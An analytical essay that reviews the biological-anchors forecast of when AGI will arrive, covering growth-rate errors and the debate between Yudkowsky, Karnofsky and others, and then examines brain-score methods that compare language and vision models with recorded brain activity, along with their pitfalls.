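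An error in the estimate of the brain's speed has a larger effect than the last column suggests. In the horizon anchors, a faster brain implies a model that does more computation each second and has more parameters, so it needs more training examples. A tenfold error in the brain's FLOP/s therefore changes the training compute by a factor of 10 × 10^0.8, or about 63. That moves the date by 3.2 years at 3.6-fold annual growth and 1.7 years at 10.7-fold. Going from the low end of Carlsmith's range (10^13 FLOP/s) to the high end (10^17 FLOP/s) moves it by about 13 years at the slower growth rate and 7 years at the faster one.

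Cotra's date therefore probably came out too late because of her growth rate, and not, as some critics say, because a brain is nothing like a computer. Correcting only the growth rate and keeping her compute requirement would have given a forecast of about 2032.

An accurate forecast wouldn't be strong evidence for the brain estimate either. At 10.7-fold annual growth, a requirement of 10^34 FLOP gives a date of 2031 and one of 10^36 gives 2033, so if AGI arrived in 2032, the date would hardly help distinguish between them. Alexander finds it encouraging that the anchors fit both the progress since 2020 and "how far it subjectively feels like it still has to go", but a feeling about the remaining distance is even less useful for choosing between powers of ten.

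Errors of many orders of magnitude are another matter. The table below applies the same formula to each anchor's median.

| Anchor | Date at 3.6-fold growth | Date at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2034 | 2028 |
| Genome | 2039 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 2052 | 2037 |

The lifetime and evolution anchors are 13 orders of magnitude apart, which puts their forecast dates 23 years apart at the slower rate and about 13 at the faster one. The difference is larger in Cotra's model. According to *Examining evolution as an upper bound for AGI timelines*, every other anchor reaches 50% by 2060, but the evolution anchor reaches it only around 2090. By then, most of the gains the model allows from better algorithms and cheaper chips have already occurred.

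Actual growth will probably slow too. Crox expects energy to become a serious constraint at around 10^29 physical FLOP, data and chip production at 10^30, and communication inside data centres at 10^31. Keeping up the present rate beyond about 2030 would also require each leading company to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres for the next generation of models. In Crox's conservative scenario, physical compute and algorithms each end up improving only 1.5-fold a year, or 2.25-fold together. At that rate, a requirement a thousand times larger than expected would delay AGI by 8.5 years, compared with about three years at today's rate.

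Crox's changes to Davidson's model show how much the requirement can matter. Faster growth alone moved the forecast date from 2040 to late 2034. Lowering the requirement alone, from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, moved it to 2032. Both changes together moved it to late 2028. After Crox also allowed for growth to slow and tried several scenarios, the overall estimate was around 2030.

Crox based the lower requirement on a guess about current AI systems, not on a new study of the brain. The guess was that systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and Crox put their effective compute at 10^27 FLOP. Davidson had estimated that going from 1% to 100% would take six more orders of magnitude, so starting from 2.5% takes slightly less. Crox admits that the starting percentage is hard to ground in data and considers this change more debatable than the one to growth. The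 requirement still depends partly on brain comparisons, because Davidson's estimate of the gap draws in part on how animals' behaviour changes with brain size. AI Futures Project has since moved further from the brain and sets the requirement by the length of the coding tasks that models can complete.

Some critics noticed early how much the forecast depended on a few inputs. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's model, despite its detail, rested mainly on the assumption that chips would keep getting cheaper, and that there was little evidence for its forecast of algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought the model was overconfident because it used single values instead of ranges for important growth rates. *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* goes further and argues that nobody should publish an estimate that needs so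 many caveats.

That criticism seems too strong, since Crox and Alexander could find the error only because Cotra had written down every input and said which ones she had barely researched. But the critic is right that people often repeat a date without its caveats. Cotra evidently saw this danger, since she called the report a work in progress and asked readers not to post its key graphs on Facebook or Twitter.

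## Judging whether a brain-based anchor carries information

With its growth rate corrected, Cotra's model gives a date of about 2032, well inside the range that forecasters now discuss. Either the brain is a useful guide to how much computation AGI needs, or the agreement is luck. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the online forum LessWrong, had argued in advance that it would be luck. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) includes an imaginary debate with Moravec and Cotra's employer, Open Philanthropy, in which he wrote both sides.

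### Yudkowsky's argument

1. AGI becomes possible when the computation that developers can afford reaches the computation that AGI requires.
2. The requirement depends on how much developers know about building AI, and it falls as they learn.
3. Nobody knows how to measure the growth of that knowledge, or how far each advance lowers the requirement.
4. Brains and AI systems use computation so differently that the brain's figure doesn't reveal the requirement at any given level of knowledge.
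5. So the brain's figure, even if exactly right, is almost no help in dating AGI.

In symbols, AGI becomes possible in the first year t for which

C(t) ≥ R(K(t))

Here C is the available compute, K is the state of knowledge, and R is the compute that AGI requires given that knowledge. Moravec had a good graph of C. He expected a supercomputer with 10^13 operations per second by 2010, and one arrived in 2008. But he had no graph of K or R, and not knowing either one is enough to make a predicted date for AGI unreliable. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could use it to predict when the world would end without knowing today's minimum.

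Chess is good evidence that the requirement depends on knowledge. In a comment under the essay, reprinted in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), Paul Christiano compared the program that won the 1995 world computer championship with a modern one. Modern software would have won on about a fiftieth of the computing budget, while modern hardware would have cut the budget more than a thousandfold. By that measure hardware mattered more. But the software of 1995 could not reach the level of 2015 on any practical amount of hardware, so the knowledge was indispensable for new abilities, and AGI would be one.

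The claim that nobody can track knowledge is weaker. Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, pointed out in the same comments that available compute has grown by many orders of magnitude and research labour by only a few. He thinks much of the progress in software comes from progress in hardware, because researchers with more compute can run more experiments and try methods that would have been useless on smaller machines. If he is right, a graph of C also contains some information about K.

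### Computation and electric power

Yudkowsky argues by analogy with energy that comparing the computation of brains and AI systems is useless for predicting when AGI will arrive. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy in very different ways. He argues that they also use computation in very different ways, and that comparing their computation seems more sensible only because we know less about it.

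One way to test the analogy is to change power and computation separately. If engineers run the same program on a chip that uses half the power, its answers stay the same. If they keep the power fixed but use a more efficient chip to train a larger model on more data, the model usually gets better. Power affects ability only through the computation it makes possible, so computation is the more direct cause.

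Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, makes a similar point in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021). He would take an anchor based on power consumption seriously if AI improved steadily with the power usefully spent on computing, if machines were just coming within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's power consumption, and if machines that used as much power as an insect had shown insect-like abilities. He would also want no better measure to be available, but computation is a better measure than power.

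The evidence from insects is weaker than Karnofsky's list suggests. Cotra judged that DeepMind's StarCraft program used about as much computation as a honeybee's brain and was about as impressive. Alexander asked what ability the two were being compared on, since bees don't play StarCraft. Yudkowsky gave a counterexample, arguing that if matching a brain's computation were nearly enough to match its abilities, the supercomputers of 1988 should have come closer to the vision and agility of spiders.

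A closer cause can still be a poor guide if its effect depends heavily on the method. Christiano also compared evolved designs with human ones and found that nature usually does better by a few orders of magnitude, with estimates spanning about five orders of magnitude. If the computation an AI needs were uncertain by a factor of 10^5 relative to the brain, training compute under the horizon anchors would be uncertain by a factor of about 10^9, because larger models also need more examples. At the measured 10.7-fold annual growth, that factor equals just under nine years. This is a lot of uncertainty for a forecast, but much less than "almost nothing" implies. Yudkowsky's conclusion would hold only if the gap between brains and AI varied far more than the gaps in Christiano's comparison.

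Alexander raises a problem with using that comparison at all. Solar panels were several orders of magnitude less efficient than plants a few decades ago and may overtake them in a few more decades, so the gap depends on when it is measured. His objection is the same as Yudkowsky's point about knowledge.

Yudkowsky himself treats the brain as a kind of upper limit on the computing power needed. He is confident that someone who really understood minds could build one as capable as ours with fewer operations per second than the brain puts to good use. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do most of its work in parallel, while a chip can do about a billion steps in sequence each second. A fast serial machine can imitate a parallel one, but a parallel machine often can't imitate a fast serial one. Carlsmith similarly thinks that the brain's number of operations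 per second is probably enough to match its abilities, given the right software.

### When an upper bound is valid

Karnofsky's main defence is that the anchors were meant to limit the range of reasonable dates, not to identify the most likely one. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agrees that developers almost certainly won't build transformative AI by the brute-force training that Cotra's model describes, and that the model leaves out obstacles such as finding suitable data. But Cotra projects that by 2060 a developer could afford to train a model ten times the size of a brain on tasks that take enormous computation to attempt even once. Researchers would have had 40 years to solve the other problems. Karnofsky finds it hard to see why anyone would then give transformative AI less than a 25% chance by that date.

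| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he finds defensible |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | about 67% | 33% to 90% |

These ranges come from Karnofsky's judgment as well as from the model, which gives an almost 80% chance of transformative AI by 2100. He would normally take "I'd be mildly surprised if it didn't happen" to mean 60 to 65%, but he uses 50% for 2060 because he thinks such a large claim carries a burden of proof. His bound is not firm, since it leaves a one-in-three chance of no transformative AI this century.

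The bound is valid only if the brute-force method works once someone can afford it. Yudkowsky doubted that it would, suspecting that a GPT model scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he expected of GPT-4. Nobody has tested exactly that, because nobody has trained a GPT with 3 × 10^14 parameters. Still, neural networks have gone far beyond GPT-4 with new training methods and the same basic approach. Karnofsky's weaker claim, that something not too different from GPT would be a strong contender, has held up much better.

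The forecast also depends on how soon the compute becomes affordable. In Cold Takes' *Replies to Ancient Tweets*, Karnofsky answers a critic who thought Cotra expected chips to improve too quickly. Cotra had also run a conservative version, in which prices fall more slowly and hardware efficiency never improves more than 10,000-fold. That version still gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2100.

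Data may be the weakest part of the bound. In the comments under Karnofsky's reply, a reader, greghb, argued that language models were a lucky case because the internet already held a vast supply of text suited to training them. For many other tasks, nobody knows what the right training data would look like, and more compute doesn't produce it. Karnofsky answered that this was one of the most compelling objections to the method, and stronger than the points Yudkowsky had concentrated on. He still expected developers to turn most of their money and effort to data if it became the main obstacle, and he thought several decades was a long time for them to succeed.

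A valid upper bound should change the forecasts only of people who expect a later date. Karnofsky was addressing the common feeling that transformative AI is nowhere close. He says the anchors give people who expect it soon for other reasons no argument for changing their minds. By 2026, most of the forecasts that Astral Codex Ten describes ran from the late 2020s to the 2040s, so a bound at 2060 should hardly affect them. The bound is still an argument against confidence that AGI is more than a century away.

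### Using one estimate as both a bound and a median

Yudkowsky objects to using such an estimate as a median, as if errors in both directions were equally likely, when one can see which way it is wrong. In his example, an earlier forecaster put the computation in all of evolution at 10^43 operations and used that as a central guess for AGI. The figure was predictably too high, because evolution searches blindly and people were bound to find a method that needed less computation. He thinks Cotra made the same mistake with the methods of 2020.

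The imaginary Open Philanthropy makes the good point that Yudkowsky can't complain both that Cotra's method might not work and that her date is predictably too late. If the method would work, her date is an upper bound and probably too late, but if it might not work, the date is neither a bound nor predictably too late. Yudkowsky concedes that there is "some justice" in this. He now claims that we can learn very little about the date from biology and, separately, that his own view of AI makes Cotra's date look too late.

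The real Cotra had discussed the problem in her report. She wrote that the model probably overstates the chance of transformative AI in the near term, when data or testing might hold it up, and understates it in the long term, when someone may have found a cheaper route. She treated the result as a rough central estimate on the assumption that these errors roughly cancel. A calculation with invented numbers shows how they might. The model gives a 46% chance that enough compute will be affordable by 2050. Suppose there is an 80% chance that everything else is ready by then, and an independent 20% chance that someone has found a cheaper route:

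1 − (1 − 0.46 × 0.8) × (1 − 0.2) ≈ 49%

The first adjustment alone would give 37%, and the second alone would give 57%. So the same estimate can be a bound before the adjustments and a median after both, but the median then depends on two judgments unrelated to the brain.

### How much the biology contributes

Nostalgebraist, whom Alexander quotes at length, objects that a complicated model can depend on just one or two inputs. If chips keep getting cheaper indefinitely, every requirement eventually becomes affordable, even re-running evolution, and the anchors only affect how long that takes. Nostalgebraist praised Cotra for saying which inputs she had researched least, but complained "that she spent time on the wrong things". Alexander replies that every forecast has background assumptions and that a model which turns them into a date is still useful. But he grants that the general point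 was right, as the error over algorithms showed.

Alexander's test in 2022 had not revealed this. He changed the weights on the anchors, the limit on spending, economic growth, chip prices and algorithmic progress all at once, and the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. But he had assumed faster algorithmic progress along with slower chip progress and lower spending, so the changes partly cancelled out. Changing one input at a time would have been more informative.

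We can use the same idea to see how much the biology contributes. Imagine a forecaster who knows only that AGI requires somewhere between GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP and an upper limit, and who gives each order of magnitude in that range the same probability. The table compares this forecaster's predictions with Cotra's, assuming that the measured 10.7-fold annual growth continues.

| Assumption about the requirement | Median (FLOP) | Date |
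|---|---|---|
| Even spread from 10^23 to 10^41 | 10^32 | 2029 |
| Even spread from 10^23 to 10^60 | 3 × 10^41 | 2038 |
| Cotra's weighted anchors | 10^35 | 2032 |

All of Cotra's work on brain-sized networks, horizons and genomes moves the date three years from the one in the first line. Raising the upper limit from the evolution anchor's 10^41 to an arbitrary 10^60 moves it nine years. If growth slows, both gaps get longer, but the second remains about three times the first. Biology's most informative contribution is therefore a limit on how much computation a developer could need in the worst case, and that limit comes from the evolution anchor, the most ridiculed of the anchors.

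### Nematodes and averages

People laugh at the evolution anchor because nearly all the animals in it are nematodes, which are tiny worms. After Alexander's retrospective appeared in February 2026, a critic replied on LessWrong that nematodes account for more than 90% of the computation. The critic thought it obvious that what individual nematodes compute has no bearing on how humans evolved, and that Cotra should have thrown the figure out.

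Including the worms makes little difference to the size of the anchor. Removing 90% of the total lowers it from 10^41 to 10^40, or about one year at the measured growth rate, and removing 99.9% lowers it by about three years. An upper bound only has to be high enough, so including computation that evolution didn't need doesn't undermine it either. Karnofsky says that he regards the evolution anchor as a particularly conservative bound and that people may reasonably reject it as a median. The anchor also omits the computation needed to simulate the animals' surroundings, which is a more serious worry for an upper bound.

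The critic's broader complaint is about averaging. Combining several rough guesses works when each is only slightly wrong. If five numbers in a calculation are each off by a factor of 2, in random directions, the typical error in the result is:

2^√5 ≈ 4.7

An estimate built from several rough numbers can be impressive for a guess, but it fails when one of the numbers has no connection to reality. The critic's own estimate of the number of car dealerships in the United States was off by a factor of about ten. Averaging separate estimates helps when they measure the same thing with independent errors, as two studies of malaria nets might. Cotra's anchors are rival guesses about what AGI requires, and if the method behind them is bad, collecting more of them doesn't help.

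Alexander's defence is that the highest and lowest anchors cancel, so dropping them barely changes the median. The critic compares this to an economist who forecasts 2.5% growth but includes a 10% chance of the Second Coming and a 10% chance that aliens arrive with advanced technology. The median might look sensible, but a prime minister would be right to distrust the forecast. This comparison seems too harsh on Cotra, whose extreme anchors at least describe processes that produced human intelligence. But even if those anchors barely change the median, they can still distort the probability of an unusually early or late date, and the chance of an early date matters a good deal to someone deciding whether to prepare now.

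A commenter on the critic's post, not the critic, argued that nobody should publish an estimate with so many caveats. In 2015 this commenter had to forecast the 2025 market for carbon-fibre car parts. Reasonable assumptions gave answers that differed by more than a factor of 1,000, so the commenter persuaded the company to publish a chart of possible developments instead of a number. Cotra's case is different because her users needed to know whether transformative AI this century was plausible at all, and a range of several orders of magnitude can be enough to judge that.

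### Whether reasoning models were the predicted shift

Yudkowsky expected researchers to find a new approach that would make Cotra's calculation irrelevant. The critic thinks this happened in 2024 with reasoning models such as o1, which write out long chains of steps before they answer and so use more computation on each question. GPT-5 probably took at most ten times the training compute of GPT-4, while each earlier generation had taken about a hundred times as much as the one before, so larger training runs can't explain all of the progress. Alexander agrees that the length of tasks AI could complete began to rise faster around then, but thinks the change was too small to count as a new paradigm or to explain most of Cotra's error. A commenter under the critic's post takes a similar view, because extra computation on each question soon costs more than hiring a person.

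Yudkowsky's essay supports either reading. He predicted that AGI's makers would use "an algorithmically different approach that eats computing power in a different way", and reasoning models do use computing power differently. But he also asked what would happen if the first AGI had an important component that wasn't a neural network. Reasoning models are neural networks trained by adjusting parameters, like their predecessors.

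His discussion of mixtures of experts is the most helpful guide. In 2021 he gave them as an example of a possible advance, though he didn't expect them to lead anywhere. He considered them part of the existing paradigm, but said that even a shift that small would upset Cotra's calculation if it cut costs by more than half in two years. Mixtures of experts are now common in large models, and efficiency has tripled each year, which far exceeds his threshold. A forecaster can allow for that by raising one growth rate in Cotra's model, but no growth rate could describe the larger shift, which hasn't happened yet.

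### What the wrong date shows

Cotra's date is "wrong" only in that most forecasters now expect an earlier one. If transformative AI arrives by 2036, an outcome to which her best-guess settings gave 18%, the evidence would favour a rival who had given it 50% by a likelihood ratio of 0.50 / 0.18, or about 2.8, which is modest. Yudkowsky can't claim even that much support, because he deliberately gave no probabilities. He said only that his behaviour seemed to imply a median "well before 2050". Alexander also mentions that Yudkowsky made a bet, not entirely seriously, with the economist Bryan Caplan at even odds on 2030.

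He was right about the direction of Cotra's error and partly right about the reason. He argued that researchers actively look for more efficient methods and that her rate of algorithmic progress didn't capture this, and algorithms did improve much faster than she assumed. His advice to expect no more than about two years' warning also looks sensible, given that Cotra's own median moved by ten years between 2020 and 2022.

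Cotra was right that AI would keep improving as developers used more compute, and that gains from better algorithms could be measured as a multiple of compute. This supports the form of her model, in which compute and knowledge can substitute for each other. It supports her brain-based estimate much less, because steady improvement with scale is about equally likely whether AGI requires 10^30 FLOP or 10^38. Someone can therefore accept her account of scaling and still agree with Yudkowsky that the brain was the wrong basis for estimating how much compute AGI requires.

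Yudkowsky also suspected that Cotra's median had a psychological source. The writer Charles Platt had joked that forecasts always put AGI thirty years away, and hers put it about 32 years away. Karnofsky replied that past forecasts don't fit the rule closely. Matthew Barnett fitted a line to them in the comments and agreed, although with forecasts later than 2100 excluded, AGI was typically put 25 years away. Any tendency to forecast about thirty years weakened once people could watch models improve, and many forecasts are now much shorter.

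### What forecasters use now

Forecasters have mostly kept Cotra's framework and replaced its biological anchors. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the team that wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, was already doing this in 2021. In the comments under Yudkowsky's essay, he wrote that 10^35 FLOP would probably be enough with 2020 algorithms. He called the brain-sized network a reasonable anchor but didn't think it deserved much weight. AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, now uses the length of coding tasks instead. Epoch AI has mainly contributed measurements of how fast compute and algorithms improve, which don't involve the brain. Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, expects that Cotra's median is now earlier than the 2040 she gave in 2022.

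The usual measure of ability is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Because this measures ability directly, a forecaster doesn't have to guess how computation turns into ability. The forecaster still has to say how long a horizon is enough, which is the problem in Yudkowsky's joke about IQ. AI Futures Project guessed that AI would begin to speed up its own development substantially at a horizon between a few weeks and a few months. Alexander warns that the matching number on the published graphs could be quite different.

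Even so, the remaining uncertainty is much smaller. A few weeks and a few months are two or three doublings apart, while the 10^24 FLOP of a human lifetime and the 10^41 FLOP of evolution are 56 doublings apart. The narrower range is still a guess, but forecasters can check it against what models do as their horizons grow. They have no comparable check for the amount of computation in a brain.

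## Measuring whether a model's internal activity resembles the brain's

To compare a model with the brain, neuroscientists usually calculate a brain score, which measures how well the model's internal activity predicts recorded brain activity. This looks for a closer resemblance than synapse counts and FLOP/s, which compare only size. According to the LessWrong post *Do deep neural networks have brain-like representations?*, some researchers take high scores as evidence that artificial networks converge on the brain's representations, the patterns of activity that stand for things in the world.

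### How researchers calculate a brain score

A typical study goes like this:

1. Show people or monkeys a set of images or sentences and record their brain activity. With people, researchers often use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in small cubes of tissue called voxels. With monkeys, they can record single neurons through electrodes.
2. Give the model the same images or sentences and save the activations of one of its layers.
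3. Take most of the stimuli, say 80%, and fit a regression that predicts each voxel's response from the activations.
4. Use the fitted regression to predict the responses to the other 20%, and calculate the correlation between the predicted and recorded responses.
5. Divide by the noise ceiling, which is the best prediction score that the reliability of the recordings allows, and average over the voxels.

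For a layer with n activations, the two formulas are:

predicted response = w1 × activation 1 + w2 × activation 2 + … + wn × activation n + constant

brain score = correlation of predicted and recorded responses / noise ceiling

The test on held-out stimuli is essential because a regression with more weights than sentences can reproduce every response it was fitted to, including the noise. GPT2-XL, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, has 1,600 activations in each layer, while one widely used set of recordings covers only 243 sentences. Most researchers also use ridge regression, which reduces this overfitting by penalising large weights.

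The noise ceiling is needed because a neuron's response to the same picture varies from one showing to the next. Researchers measure the reliability of the recordings by repeating the pictures, splitting the repeats into two halves and correlating the halves. Even a perfect model's correlation with the recordings can't exceed the square root of that reliability, which is the noise ceiling. If the reliability is 0.64, the ceiling is 0.8, and a raw correlation of 0.4 is divided by 0.8 to give a brain score of 0.5. *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026) also corrects for unreliable predictions and then squares the result. Squaring would turn 0.5 into 25%, so the same finding can appear as 0.4, 0.5 or 25%.

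A score that is high relative to the ceiling can also go with a very small raw effect. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2025) used fMRI recordings with an estimated ceiling of 0.32 and reported a top score of 0.65. Since that score is twice the ceiling, it must be the raw correlation divided by the ceiling. The raw correlation was then about 0.21, which accounts for roughly 4% of the variation in the recorded signal. Most of the other 96% may be noise, but 0.65 is still not the share of the brain's language processing that the model reproduces.

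### Comparing distances instead

Representational similarity analysis, which Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced in 2008, compares a model with the brain without using regression. For each pair of stimuli, researchers calculate the distance between the two patterns of brain activity, usually as 1 minus their correlation. They do the same with the model's activations and then correlate the two sets of distances.

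| Pair of pictures | Distance in the brain | Distance in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Dog and wolf | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Dog and car | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Wolf and car | 0.8 | 0.9 |

In this invented example, the correlation is 0.93 because the dog is close to the wolf, and the car is far from both, in the brain's activity as well as the model's. A real study uses many more pairs. For example, 243 sentences give 29,403 pairs.

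Without a regression, researchers can't make a poor model look good by reweighting a few useful activations. But every activation counts equally, so a model that represents everything the brain represents can score low if it also represents many other things. A high score can also come from a single broad grouping. The model in the example might separate animals from cars by fur, by shape or by the grass the animals stand on, and the distances would be about the same.

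### Scores that reached the ceiling

In 2018 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues at MIT launched Brain-Score, a public ranking of image-recognition networks. *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur* describes how Brain-Score handles recordings from monkeys. The software condenses each layer's activations to 300 numbers, fits a regression on some images and tests it on others. It then reports the median score over the neurons in a visual area, such as the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, which is important for recognising objects.

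Schrimpf and colleagues extended the approach to language in 2021. They tested how well 43 language models predicted three sets of brain recordings: fMRI scans of ten people reading short passages, recordings from electrodes on the brains of five people reading single sentences, and fMRI scans of five people listening to stories. GPT2-XL did best, and in one dataset it accounted for 100% of the variation that the noise ceiling allowed. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to predict the brain recordings better, which Schrimpf and colleagues took as evidence that the brain works by prediction. They wrote that AI developers were converging on designs that "might capture key aspects of language processing" in people.

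Untrained models, whose parameters are still random, also scored surprisingly well, although they can't produce a sentence. Schrimpf and colleagues suggested that the design of these networks, called transformers, makes them somewhat brain-like even before training. It is also possible that a network can score well without knowing any language.

### Sentence length and position

Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, tested that possibility on the same recordings. They focused on the people who read short passages of three or four sentences. They first gave the regression only five numbers per sentence, one for its length in words and four for its position in the passage. Then they added more complex features one at a time. The percentages below are averages over the two experiments in the dataset.

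| Features in the regression | Variation in brain activity predicted |
|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 2.2% |
| The same, plus a fixed list of numbers for each word | 3.2% |
| The same, plus which sense of each word applies | 3.3% |
| The same, plus sentence structure | 3.5% |
| The same, plus GPT2-XL | 3.8% |
| GPT2-XL alone | 3.4% |

Length and position alone did about 65% as well as GPT2-XL, and adding the fixed word lists raised that to 94%. A word's fixed list is the same wherever the word appears, so it can't reflect how words combine into a sentence. GPT2-XL added less than half a percentage point beyond these.

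Adding the untrained version of GPT2-XL to sentence length and position did not measurably improve predictions of brain activity. Feghhi and colleagues also explained how an untrained network can contain information about length and position. GPT-2 attaches a set of numbers to each word to mark its place in the text, and these numbers differ by position even before training. One of the network's arithmetic steps also gives each word's activations a slightly positive average, so longer sentences get larger totals when researchers add up the activations over a sentence.

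Word position may reflect something meaningful in the brain's activity. In the electrode recordings, activity builds up from the start of a sentence to its end, and earlier research linked this to the construction of meaning. But a feature that only marked word position did 91% as well as GPT2-XL on these recordings, so we can't tell from the score whether a model builds up meaning the way the brain does or only counts words.

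### A leak between training and test data

Another problem with the 2021 scores was how the researchers separated training data from test data. fMRI signals change slowly, so responses to neighbouring sentences are similar whatever the sentences are about. For example, if someone reads two four-sentence passages and is more alert during the first, the responses to its sentences may be similar partly because of that alertness.

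| | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Sentence 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response to passage A | 7 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Response to passage B | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

A random split might hold out sentence A3 and sentence B2 for testing. A rule that ignores the words and guesses the average of the other sentences in the passage gives:

A3: (7 + 8 + 7) / 3 = 7.3, recorded 8

B2: (2 + 3 + 2) / 3 = 2.3, recorded 3

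The guesses are very good, but they depend entirely on which sentences were close together in time. If the researchers hold out all of passage A instead, the rule has no neighbouring sentences to use, and the best available guess for every sentence in A is the average of passage B, 2.5.

In *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) built a baseline that works much like this rule. With random splits, it predicted brain activity about as well as GPT2-XL or better in all three datasets. It also accounted for over 80% of the variation that GPT2-XL explained in the passage data, over 50% in the electrode data and nearly all of it in the story data. When the researchers held out whole passages, sentences or stories, the baseline necessarily fell to zero. GPT2-XL's score also fell but stayed above zero, so the leak had inflated the score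 but was not its only source.

The leak affected the conclusions as well as the scores. In the passage data, the GPT2-XL layers that scored best with random splits scored worst when whole passages were held out. Among the 34 models that process words in context, skill at predicting the next word no longer correlated with the brain score. The correlation reappeared only when Hadidi and colleagues included two much simpler models, which use a fixed list of numbers for each word.

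The seemingly minor choice of how to summarise a model's activations over a sentence also affected which models scored higher. When Hadidi and colleagues used the activations at the end of each sentence in the passage data, models that read only from left to right significantly outperformed models that read in both directions in 51% of comparisons. When they averaged or summed the activations over the sentence, this happened in fewer than 10%.

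The two critical papers share most of their authors and all of their data, so they aren't independent tests. Samuel Nastase, a neuroscientist who reviewed the second paper in *Open reviews* (2025), called it "unequivocally correct" about the errors but worried that readers would dismiss the whole field. The datasets were small and unusual, and larger studies, including one with fMRI recordings from 100 people, did find that models better at predicting the next word also tend to be better at predicting brain activity. Hadidi and colleagues now make the same point. Of 28 studies they checked that used other datasets, only one had used random splits. In their preprint, *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*, they wrote that such illusions "emerge" from fragile methods, but in the published title they claim only that spurious alignment "can emerge".

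### Backgrounds and other shortcuts in vision

Visual scores have similar weaknesses. Photographs of boats nearly always contain water, so a network that detects water but not boats could still predict the activity of a neuron that responds to boats. Placing objects on unrelated backgrounds breaks that link, but neurons in visual areas may respond to the background too. Part of a network's score can then come from predicting those responses, even if the researchers present it as a score for recognising objects. Showing the same objects on new backgrounds, or the backgrounds alone, would separate responses to objects from responses to backgrounds.

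Holding out photographs for testing does not remove this kind of shortcut, because the test images contain the same backgrounds as the training images. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* therefore tested 38 networks on different kinds of images from those used to fit the regression. A model of a neuron should work for any image, including kinds that nobody considered when building it.

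Flexible regressions also make it hard to tell which of several networks is the right one. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* shows this with 20 vision models and 4.5 million human judgments about which of three objects is the odd one out. The researchers fitted every model to the judgments, used each in turn to generate artificial answers, and checked whether the model that had produced the answers also fitted them best. The best-fitting model was not always the one that had produced the answers. In a review that Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Publication* summarises, Golan, Schütt and Kriegeskorte recommend testing models on stimuli chosen to make their predictions disagree. If two networks predict the same responses to photographs of dogs, testing them on more such photographs won't help to choose between them.

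### One study in which nothing passed

The most sweeping negative result comes from Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, a reanalysis of recordings from 30 people who watched films or listened to stories and a podcast. A language model had to pass four tests, which Jia calls L-PACT:

1. It must predict brain activity better than simple features and better than every one of several control models, such as random numbers that change as slowly as the real activations.
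2. The pattern of its scores across recording sites must resemble the pattern found between brains.
3. Removing a particular kind of information from the model must damage the predictions where that information should matter.
4. The resemblance must be reasonably large compared with how well brain recordings match each other.

None of the 146 combinations that Jia evaluated passed any of these tests. Looser rules would have produced many apparent successes. In the first test, for example, 196 of the 414 comparisons beat the simple features, but in each case some control did at least as well.

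Jia also checked whether the tests could be passed by trying cases where a resemblance should exist. Artificial data with a known signal passed all four tests. In the film recordings, one session of brain activity passed the second test as a match for another on all nine measures. But when Jia compared different people who had listened to the podcast, one person's brain activity passed as a match for another's on none of the nine. A language model's failure on the podcast data is therefore weak evidence that it differs from a brain.

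The data were also sparse in places. One dataset supplied 378 of the 414 comparisons in the first test but had only one recording session suitable for the second. Jia used data that others had already processed and left out combinations that lacked some of the necessary information.

*Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (Jia, 2026), published a month later by the same author, reported a milder result. In the film and podcast data, 67 of 432 combinations passed a test of prediction alone. If the real model and its nine controls were equally good, the model would come first by chance about 43 times, so 67 is a modest success at best. But the test was also hard to pass, because some of the controls were versions of the same model with the layers swapped or the earlier context removed, and these still contain much of the model's information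 about language. The eight models tested had at most 1.7 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the far larger models of 2026.

Jia's work is good evidence that a positive brain score alone does not establish a deeper resemblance, but much weaker evidence that no such resemblance exists.

### Predicting the model from the brain

A brain score normally measures how well a model's internal activity predicts the brain's. In *Reverse Predictivity*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2026, Sabine Muzellec, Kohitij Kar and colleagues also tested how well the brain's activity predicts the model's. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), they used 1,320 images of things such as bears, faces and chairs. They recorded from macaque IT cortex and fitted regressions in both directions.

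The usual brain score doesn't penalise a network for having activity that the brain lacks. Networks with high scores predicted about 50% of the variation in the neurons' responses, but the neurons were much worse at predicting the networks, which often contained units that the researchers couldn't predict from the recordings at all. Suppose a network has 100 units, of which 50 track exactly what the neurons track and 50 track something unrelated. A regression from the network to the neurons can give the unrelated units zero weight and score 100%. In the other direction, the neurons predict half of the units perfectly and the rest not at all, so the average is 50%.

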